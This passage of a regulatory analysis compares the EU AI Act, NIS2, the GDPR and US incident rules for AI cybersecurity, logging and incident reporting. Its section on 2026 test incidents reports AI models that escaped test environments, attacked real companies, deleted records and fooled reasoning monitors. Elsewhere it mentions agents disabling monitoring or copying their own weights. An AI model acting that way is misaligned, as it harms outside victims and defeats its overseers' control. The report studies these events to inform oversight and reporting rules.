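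Article 15's cybersecurity requirement is that a system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, output or performance. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool a model, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws, none of which NIS2 or the GDPR mentions. Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general requirement should cover it, because someone who hides text in a letter to change a system's output is an outsider. It is less clear whether the requirement covers jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues place them closer to cybersecurity, but a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

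Article 15 therefore treats problems caused on purpose as a matter of cybersecurity and accidental ones as a matter of robustness. Nolte and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the EU Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of cybersecurity includes accidents. A certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15, so it is unclear which definition certifiers should use. They also note that the AI Act does not define "consistent" performance, and that it regulates whole systems while most research tests models alone. For example, a model might resist altered scans in a laboratory but fail in a hospital because other software compresses the scans first.

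### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

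NIS2 applies to an AI developer only if it also falls into a category the directive covers, such as cloud provider. Article 55 of the AI Act closes this gap by requiring the developer of a sufficiently capable model to protect the model's weights, whatever else the developer sells. The duty to assess systemic risks also goes beyond protecting data and services, because a model can pose such risks even when it works normally and its weights are secure.

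The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published for developers in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter has separate commitments for safety and security measures but places both in one risk management process. This is close to what Qi and colleagues proposed.

Under the security commitment, a developer first states which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and non-state outside groups, which roughly matches level 3 of RAND's five security levels. An auditor can then compare the safeguards with a stated threat, which SP 800-53 does not provide for. The developer must encrypt stored weights, keep a register of the devices that hold them, restrict who and what can access them, and have outsiders test its defences. Samwald and colleagues extend the idea of an insider threat to the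 models, so developers must also guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages its work.

The commitment ends once the developer publishes the model's weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. Both limits are sensible for preventing theft, since a thief could download that model or a better one, but they do not help a hospital that downloads a public model.

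Article 55 lets developers rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act until a European standard is available. But under the Code's own terms, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that do not follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

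The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards became available, but the Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules could therefore take effect while some standards are unfinished.

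| System | Does Article 15 or 55 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's CV screening model | Article 15, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital's emergency triage model | Article 15, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical scanner that needs outside safety approval | Article 15, through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Bank's fraud detector | Neither, because Annex III exempts fraud detection | – |
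| Hospital's booking agent | Probably neither, if it only books appointments | – |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |

A triage model may also be a medical device, which would put it under both annexes and make it debatable which date applies to it. The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

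Systems already on sale can stay outside the rules for longer. If a company starts selling a triage model in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design after 2 December without meeting Article 15. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design. Suppliers update AI models often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them.

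### When compliance with one law counts for another

The AI Act gives special weight to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider can comply in other ways, but then has to show that it meets the requirements.

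A high-risk AI system can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on hardware and software products. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part of Article 15. The European Parliament and Council copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings and provide security updates. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first high-risk rules.

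The maker of a recruitment program could use one set of security documents for both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, but would still have to show separately that the program is accurate and robust. The seller of a triage model may not have this option, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, are preparing a standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. The draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), known as prEN 18282, sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack named in Article 15. It also covers testing and the criteria for passing. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its documents.

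The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity. A provider that tests its model thoroughly for poisoning could still run it on a server with a default password, so it needs another standard for the server. The comment period ends on 15 July 2026, according to the German listing, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CEN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) lists the draft as not harmonised, so following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

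ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, has already finished a broader standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. They include ordinary safeguards, such as inventories and access control, as well as measures specific to AI. For example, the standard recommends that developers record at least the source of public training data, such as a web address, and when they obtained it. This helps them check later whether they collected a page that an attacker had poisoned.

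The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link EN 304 223 to any EU law, so the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It may help more under NIS2. Because it is a European standard, the hospital could cite it to an inspector with more confidence than an American profile.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It has 38 controls and a structure similar to that of ISO/IEC 27001. Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that a certificate shows that an organisation has a working management system, but not that a particular AI system meets the AI Act. A supplier could hold the certificate and still sell an inaccurate triage model. European standards bodies are writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the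 quality management the Act requires. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the standard means compliance with the whole Act.

The AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. Under the 2026 amendments, they can refer to or copy the relevant parts of their GDPR impact assessment instead of repeating the work.

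### Access logging in four frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework or law to those of another. Organisations use crosswalks to see which of their existing controls meet a new requirement. Access logging, which records who used a system and when, seems easy to match because security teams commonly do it.

Under SP 800-53, an organisation chooses which events to log (AU-02), records what happened, when, where and who was involved (AU-03), and keeps the records for a period it sets (AU-11). The more detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers and similar companies also require logs. Article 21 of NIS2 does not mention them, but the hospital would struggle to handle incidents without them. A hospital that has to prove its security was appropriate under the GDPR will want to show who opened a patient's file, although the GDPR does not mention access logs.

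Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build automatic event recording into high-risk systems. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

| Framework | Main purpose of the log | How long to keep it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Investigating misuse of the system | A period the organisation sets | An auditor |
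| NIS2 | Detecting and handling incidents | No period set for hospitals | The cybersecurity authority |
| GDPR | Protecting the people the data describes | No longer than necessary | The data protection authority or a court |
| AI Act | Tracing risks to health, safety and rights | At least six months | An assessment before sale, and market authorities afterwards |

Suppose the hospital's log shows that a nurse's account opened patient 5538's file at 14:02. This entry is useful under all four frameworks. Under a new AI Act rule on sensitive data, a provider that uses patients' ethnicity to test a model for bias must control and document who has access to the data. An ordinary access log can meet much of this requirement.

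But suppose the model then wrongly rated the patient's chest pain as not urgent, and the nurse accepted the rating. The access log would not show that the rating was wrong. To investigate the error, the hospital needs to know which version of the model was running, what rating it gave and whether the nurse changed it. A crosswalk that matches "access logging" to Article 12 would hide this gap, even if both entries in the table were correct.

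The retention periods don't match either. If the hospital deletes logs after 90 days, it can satisfy AU-11 but not the AI Act. If it keeps everything for ten years to be safe, including the full text of every note sent to the model, it would probably breach the GDPR, because the logs contain personal data.

The GDPR gives patients rights over the log that NIS2 does not. In *Pankki S* (2023), the CJEU held that people can learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, but usually not which employees did so. A log built only for security investigators may not record why staff opened each record, and the hospital may struggle to extract one patient's entries.

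The laws also require different proof. An assessment before sale can show that the triage model is able to record its ratings, but it takes an audit of the hospital to show that the records are kept. That audit can't establish whether the model records the right events. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the supplier may hold the ratings while the hospital holds the record of who saw them. The hospital would then need a contract that lets it combine the two after an error.

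ETSI EN 304 223 goes further than most security guidance by recommending that organisations analyse their logs for unwanted outputs and gradual changes in a model's behaviour, as well as for intruders. A hospital that followed this advice would be more likely to notice the chest pain errors, provided its logs contained the ratings.

### One set of controls or several

Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the AI Act, and argues that crosswalks often make them look interchangeable. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation is managed, the NIST framework covers how it handles risk, and the Act covers particular systems and the companies responsible for them. A single control may therefore meet parts of several requirements, and some requirements may need more than one control.

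The three also judge risk differently. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, while the NIST framework calls for measuring its risk in context. A hospital might measure the remaining risk of a triage model as low, but the model would still be high-risk under the Act. Risk also has two meanings within prEN 18282, which defines cybersecurity risk as loss or disruption from an incident, and risk generally as the likelihood and severity of harm. If the model gives a wrong rating without any incident, that is a risk in the general sense but not a cybersecurity risk.

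Dhiman proposes a single library of controls and evidence that links each control to every requirement it serves. The organisation would record its legal, contextual and organisational judgements of risk separately, so that a favourable judgement of one kind can't override the others. Dhiman expects that companies would then not need separate programmes for certification, risk management and law, each with its own list of AI systems.

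The argument that the scheme would reduce duplication is plausible, but Dhiman describes the scheme as conceptual and leaves it to future work to test how many duplicated controls it removes in real organisations. The scheme also groups requirements under eight broad headings. Logging comes under "transparency, documentation & records", which lists the Act's articles alongside the NIST framework's general aim of accountable and transparent AI. An engineer could not learn from that entry what to log or when to delete the logs. The three instruments compared do not include NIS2 or the GDPR, so the hospital would have to add them itself.

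Separate sets of controls make it harder to mistake compliance with one law for compliance with another. A data protection officer who looks only at the GDPR is more likely to notice that a log holds too much about patients. But separate sets of controls can give the same engineers conflicting instructions. The security team might tell them to keep every prompt while the data protection officer tells them to delete every prompt, with nobody responsible for choosing settings that satisfy both.

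The requirements are easiest to combine when each one sets a minimum. If three laws support encryption and one contract specifies a particular strength, the hospital can satisfy them all by using the strongest encryption required. The same is mostly true of least privilege, but not of logs, because the AI Act sets a minimum retention period and the GDPR limits how much the hospital may keep and for how long.

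The hospital can still run one logging system, with different rules for different parts of the record. It could keep the model's version, the model's rating and the nurse's correction for a year, under a code instead of the patient's name. It could delete its extra copies of the notes much sooner. One team would maintain the system, but the hospital would check it against each law separately. This seems better than full integration or full separation, although it takes staff who understand how the laws differ, and a small clinic may have to pay for advice.

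The links between controls and laws also need regular updating. According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI law let companies cite the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A company with a single library of controls would have had to correct the link to Colorado's law, but could have left its logs and access limits unchanged.

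## When an AI failure counts as a reportable incident

Each law defines an incident differently, so an organisation that uses one set of controls to meet several laws may still have to report the same failure to several authorities, or may not have to report it at all. The table compares five definitions. A CSIRT (computer security incident response team) is a national body that helps organisations deal with attacks and outages.

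| Definition | Is an attacker needed? | Whose loss counts? | How grave? | Who reports to whom? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "cybersecurity incident" | No | Whoever owns the information or system | Imminent danger is enough | Federal civilian agencies to CISA | One hour |
| NIS2 "significant incident" | No | The entity or others | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others | Essential and important entities to the CSIRT or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
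| GDPR "personal data breach" | No | The people the data describes | Any likely risk to their rights | The controller to the data protection authority | 72 hours |
| AI Act "serious incident" | No | People, property, the environment, critical infrastructure | Death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights law | The provider to the market surveillance authority | 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |
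| NIST "control incident" | No, and an attacker's instructions rule it out | Nobody has to lose anything | A "significant" action | AI developers to the government, voluntarily | No binding deadline |

### What each definition requires

US federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines an incident as anything that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require federal civilian agencies to report a potential compromise within one hour of their security or IT staff identifying it. Agencies must also report major incidents to Congress within seven days. For everyone else, reporting to CISA under these guidelines is voluntary.

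Under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, operators of critical infrastructure will eventually have to report too, within 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. CISA expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). On 10 November the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA has meanwhile expanded its reporting form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which help to describe a break-in but not a model's own mistake.

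Under the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Entities have to report only significant incidents, including those that could cause severe disruption but have not yet done so. The entity must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of the notification. It must say in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, so accidents count as well. Reporting does not in itself increase the entity's liability.

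A personal data breach under the GDPR is a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The controller does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must normally tell the people affected as well. A processor only has to tell the controller, but must do so without undue delay. If an AI supplier leaks a hospital's notes, the hospital's 72-hour reporting deadline normally starts running when the supplier informs it.

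Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrong answer can therefore count even if every system kept running and no data leaked. If a triage model underrates a patient's chest pain and the patient dies, the provider has ten days to report it, unless the model is a medical device, in which case the rules on medical devices govern the report of the death. The deadline for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure is two days.

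These duties apply to high-risk systems, so they will matter in practice only when the high-risk rules take effect, from December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

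The control incident is the newest of the five. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define it as significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. It can happen entirely on a developer's own computers. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Under NIS2, a near miss must have threatened data or services. If an agent tried to switch off its own monitoring and failed, that would be a near-miss under the agencies' definition, but a NIS2 authority might see no threat to any service.

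### Exact thresholds for digital companies

A hospital has to decide for itself what "severe" disruption means, but Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets numerical thresholds for cloud providers, search engines and similar companies. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The threshold is therefore €200,000 for an AI company with a turnover of €4 million, and €500,000, or 0.0025% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

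Some incidents are significant regardless of financial loss. These include leaks of trade secrets, so the theft of a developer's unpublished weights would normally qualify. Two incidents within six months that have the same apparent root cause also count together as significant if their combined loss exceeds the threshold. This rule could matter for AI companies because a flaw that a model has learned may cause another incident after the company thinks it has fixed it.

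A complete outage of a cloud service also meets the test if it lasts more than 30 minutes, so such an outage of a model is reportable if access to the model counts as a cloud service. The regulation's criteria are much less precise for poor answers than for interruptions. If an update makes the model's summaries worse for a week but every request still gets an answer, no availability threshold applies, and the company could argue that no data has lost its integrity.

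Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The first two deadlines are 24 and 72 hours, as under NIS2. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available for a vulnerability, and a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. An "actively exploited" vulnerability is one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. If a model under test exploits a flaw in another company's product, the product's manufacturer has to decide whether a model, or the company testing it, can be a malicious actor. A cautious manufacturer would report anyway, because customers need the fix whoever found the flaw.

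### The 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among these companies. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

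Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had set the models security exercises in which they had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a practice machine. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

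Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then reached a real security company's database. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

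Anthropic has notified all the affected parties. The table applies the definitions to the events, assuming that each law covers the companies concerned.

| Definition | For the company whose systems the model entered | For Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| US cybersecurity incident | Yes | Arguably, as a violation of law or policy |
| NIS2 significant incident | Yes, if the disruption, loss or damage was serious enough | Probably not |
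| GDPR personal data breach | Yes, if the data included personal data | Probably not |
| AI Act serious incident | No duty as a victim | Unclear |
| Control incident | No, but it suffered a cybersecurity incident | Yes |

Whether NIS2 requires the developer to report is a close question. An incident can be significant because it damages "other natural or legal persons", which includes the model's victims. But Article 23 requires entities to report incidents that significantly affect "the provision of their services", and Anthropic's own services kept running. A regulator could treat the damage to others as enough by itself. The narrower reading, which also requires a significant effect on the entity's own services, seems better because the directive is designed to ensure that authorities learn when a service people depend on is in trouble.

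The GDPR also puts the main duty on the victim, because the victim's security failed and the victim was the controller of its users' data. If the developer's test records contained copies of that data, the developer would also have to justify holding them and keep them secure.

The AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. These tests were supposed to be simulations but reached the real world by mistake, so they don't fit neatly into either category. The harm would also have to be serious enough to make the incident reportable. Bulk copying of user data could qualify as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, but the less damaging intrusions might not.

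The events best fit the definition of a control incident. The developer had asked the models to attack practice machines, so the attacks on outside companies were uninstructed. This holds even though none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope, because the agencies' definition includes "implicit" limits. An operator does not have to list every company that a model should not attack.

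The definition is harder to apply to a related case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own testing on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute operated the model and Anthropic developed it, they would have to agree on who notifies whom.

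In the incidents disclosed by Meta and Google, as in Anthropic's, one company ran the model and others suffered the intrusion. The binding duties with short deadlines fall mainly on the victims, who may be the last to find out. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company identified it only in August. Its first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A 24-hour deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does little to speed up reporting when the incident goes unnoticed for seven months.

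The later deadlines can also be too short to establish a cause. In July Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had behaved recklessly. A final report due a month after the notification might have contained only the earlier explanation. NIS2 allows a progress report when an incident is still under way, but these attacks had already ended.

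### A leaking chatbot and a power cut

Suppose an insurer's chatbot shows one customer another customer's injury claim. Under the GDPR, this is a personal data breach whether an attacker used hidden instructions or the chatbot mixed up two customers with the same name. Because the claim contains health information, the insurer would normally have to report the breach within 72 hours and might also have to tell the person concerned. If the insurer can't see the leak, as might have happened with EchoLeak, it won't know there is a breach to report.

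NIS2 does not list insurers, which report major incidents under DORA instead. If a cloud provider supplies an insurer's chatbot, whether the provider has to report an incident may depend on the cause. Under Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of a cloud service's data is significant however few users it affects. An accidental compromise is significant only if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller, or if it meets one of the general thresholds.

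Neither version is likely to be a control incident. If an attacker planted the instructions, the agencies treat the chatbot's actions as instructed. If the chatbot mixed up two names and can only answer questions, it has not taken the kind of autonomous action the definition describes. The AI Act's reporting duty would not normally apply either, because a chatbot that answers questions about claims is not usually a high-risk system.

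Suppose a power company lets a model switch lines on and off. The model misreads genuine sensor data, predicts an overload that isn't coming, and cuts off 40,000 homes for six hours. If the electricity supply counts as a service offered through the control system, which is the natural reading, this is a NIS2 incident because the error made that service unavailable. That distinguishes it from a triage model's wrong rating of one patient, which probably isn't an incident under NIS2. The disruption is probably severe, so the company would have 24 hours to send its early warning.

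The other definitions give different results. No personal data is involved, so the GDPR does not apply. The power cut was serious but reversible, so the provider might not have to report it under the AI Act as a disruption of critical infrastructure. If a patient died because a home ventilator lost power, the provider would have to report the death, since the Act covers indirect harm.

The US definition is less clear, because the company had authorised the model to switch lines, and a mistake by an authorised system is not obviously "without lawful authority". A federal agency in the same position would do better to report first and decide later whether the definition applies. CISA's guidelines leave the analysis of causes to the closing phase so that agencies can report quickly. Their list of nine attack vectors has no entry for a system that fails by itself, so the agency would have to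 choose "unknown" or "other".

The power cut is not clearly a control incident either. The agencies include in that category cases where agents operate physical equipment "in unauthorized ways", but this model used a permission it had, for the purpose it was given, and got the answer wrong.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The guidance that defines the control incident also sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They follow the CSF with some rearrangement:

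| Stage | Key practices | Related CSF functions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Govern, identify, protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Respond |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before resuming | Recover |
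| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Part of respond |

The agencies match much of their detailed advice to individual CSF outcomes. For example, they cite PR.IR-01, on protecting networks from unauthorised access and use, for their advice to let agents contact only approved addresses. Here the developer uses an outcome normally applied against intruders to contain its own agent. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which supports the agencies' view that conventional controls can prevent much of this harm.

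The CSF applies less closely to scoring the severity of control incidents. The agencies cite ID.RA-06, on choosing responses to risks, and RS.MA-03, on categorising and prioritising incidents, but neither provides a way to compare an agent that copied one file with an agent that tried to copy its own weights. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Anthropic's later tests support this advice. In a simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training appears to have reduced the problem, but a developer that relied on training alone would still expect many failures. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates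 apply outside a simulation.

Practice 4, on testing the monitors, addresses a weakness that Anthropic found in its own systems. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's written claim to be working in a simulation. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Johnson notes that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this task, because people cannot read so much data.

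The guidance also recommends independent auditors. Critics cited by Johnson say Anthropic and OpenAI already depend too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established incident response firms. Both kinds of expertise seem necessary, because an incident response firm knows how to trace an intrusion through a victim's network but may have little experience of judging whether a model's stated reasons explain its behaviour.

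### Source, target and victim

The agencies treat an AI system as the source of a control incident and a system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, so either can happen without the other. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment from its operator's account could cause a control incident without breaking into anything. If a criminal steals a model's weights, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the model took no action.

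An AI system can have roles in an incident other than source or target. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Alex Nelson (2026), a computer scientist at NIST, lists others, including the "deceiver", an AI system that helps an attacker write more convincing messages or helps a defender run a decoy. An attacker's email generator is a source of harm in the ordinary sense, but it does what its operator wants, so no control incident has occurred. A hospital that receives the email would handle it like any other attack.

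The distinction does little for a company that is the victim of a control incident. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article of 3 December, argues that the ten practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". None of them is a set of instructions for a company whose systems an agent has entered.

The guidance partly covers victims. Practice 8 calls for coordination with affected parties, and practice 2 includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. Victims can also use ordinary incident response guidance, because a company has to close the same weakness and change the same passwords whether a person or an AI agent broke in. Nelson describes the current edition of SP 800-61 as intended for every organisation's incident response teams.

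But a victim also needs evidence that only the developer has, such as transcripts that may show every command the agent ran, which files it copied and whether it left anything behind. A hospital bound by NIS2 would need this information to describe the root cause in its final report. Because the practices are voluntary, the hospital cannot use them to demand the transcripts and would have to rely on the developer's goodwill, a court or the police.

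On 2 November, a month before Parnes's article, NIST published a bulletin on its May workshop. The bulletin lists information sharing and evidence collection among the areas for future work, and both could help victims. But it refers to clarifying responsibilities among "model developers, deployers, and users", and a company that an escaped agent attacks may be none of these.

### One place to report

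In the EU, companies' most immediate complaint is that they have to report the same event several times. If an AI supplier leaks a hospital's patient notes, the hospital may have to report to both the cybersecurity authority and the data protection authority, using different forms and meeting different deadlines. The European Commission proposed a single reporting point, run by ENISA, in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. An organisation would submit its information there once, and the system would pass it to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, among other laws.

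The Commission also proposed relaxing the GDPR's rule so that controllers would have to report only breaches likely to create a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. An insurer whose chatbot revealed a customer's injury claim would probably still have to report it. If the chatbot revealed only the date of a customer's next appointment with a car mechanic, the insurer might have to report it under the current rule but not under the proposed one. The authority would then learn of fewer small leaks, which can be the first sign of a flaw that later causes a more serious one.

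A single reporting point would change where organisations report but not which failures count. Osborne Clarke's *NIS 2 Directive* (2025), a marked-up copy of the directive, shows no changes by the Commission to the definitions of "incident" and "near miss". The power company and the hospital would still have to work out whether a model's mistake had compromised a service or data. The proposal also leaves serious incidents under the AI Act outside the single point, so the provider of a high-risk system would report those separately.

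The Council of the EU also covered cyber reporting in its October negotiating position. Its stated aim is to simplify the rules, which suggests less duplicate paperwork rather than new categories of AI incident. Until a new law applies, a hospital whose AI supplier causes a significant leak of patient notes must warn the CSIRT or cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

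## Whether following a security framework makes organisations more secure

Reporting rules apply after an incident, whereas security frameworks are mainly meant to make incidents less frequent. Most research on whether the frameworks achieve this covers ordinary computer systems, not AI, and much of it measures something other than security.

### Four kinds of result

A framework can lead an organisation to adopt a policy on paper, change what its staff do, suffer fewer breaches, or cause and suffer less harm. For example, a hospital's board might approve a policy of installing urgent security updates within 30 days. The policy changes practice only if engineers install updates sooner than before, and these earlier updates reduce breaches only if attackers would otherwise have exploited the flaws they fix.

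Harm can change independently of the number of breaches. A hospital that improves its backups may cancel fewer operations even if it suffers just as many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Another hospital could prevent ten small leaks of appointment dates but then have its psychiatric records stolen, leaving it with fewer breaches but more harm.

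Governments rarely specify which of these results they want, or how much. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, even complex laws and national strategies usually describe their aims only briefly and qualitatively. Without a numerical target, researchers choose their own measures, and readers can easily mistake a study of one kind of result for evidence of another.

### The selection problem

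Careful organisations are more likely to choose to follow a framework and obtain a security certificate, and they would probably have had fewer breaches even without one. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified organisations therefore attributes the effects of this care to the certificate, an error known as selection bias.

Suppose 1,000 careful companies each have a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, and 1,000 careless companies each have a 20% chance. Certification does not change these chances, but 900 of the careful companies and only 100 of the careless ones get certified.

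| | Certified companies | Their breaches | Uncertified companies | Their breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 900 | 18 | 100 | 2 |
| Careless | 100 | 20 | 900 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 38 | 1,000 | 182 |

The breach rate is 3.8% among certified companies and 18.2% among the others. Certification prevents none of these breaches, but comparing the two rates makes it seem to prevent 79% of them. The false effect disappears if researchers compare careful certified companies with careful uncertified ones, because both groups have a breach rate of 2%. But researchers can seldom observe directly how careful a company is.

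Something similar may explain a result in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication asks staff for a second proof of identity, which does not help an organisation restore its files. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations that use it tend to have better security in general, including better ways to recover.

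Selection can also make security measures look useless or even harmful. Companies often buy protection after an attack, and banks spend heavily on security because criminals target them, so in the data better-protected organisations suffer more attacks. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple statistics can wrongly link higher security spending, or even installing updates, to more frequent compromise. Once researchers account for an organisation's exposure and the threats it faces, the quality of its security helps explain how often attackers succeed.

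Assigning organisations to a framework at random would avoid the problem, but none of the 18 studies did this. Few were designed to test cause and effect.

### Changes in spending and practice

ENISA surveys organisations every year about their security spending and practices. The latest edition, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), surveyed 1,080 professionals, 83% of them at large enterprises. About 70% named compliance with laws such as NIS2 as a main reason for their organisation's security spending, well ahead of any other.

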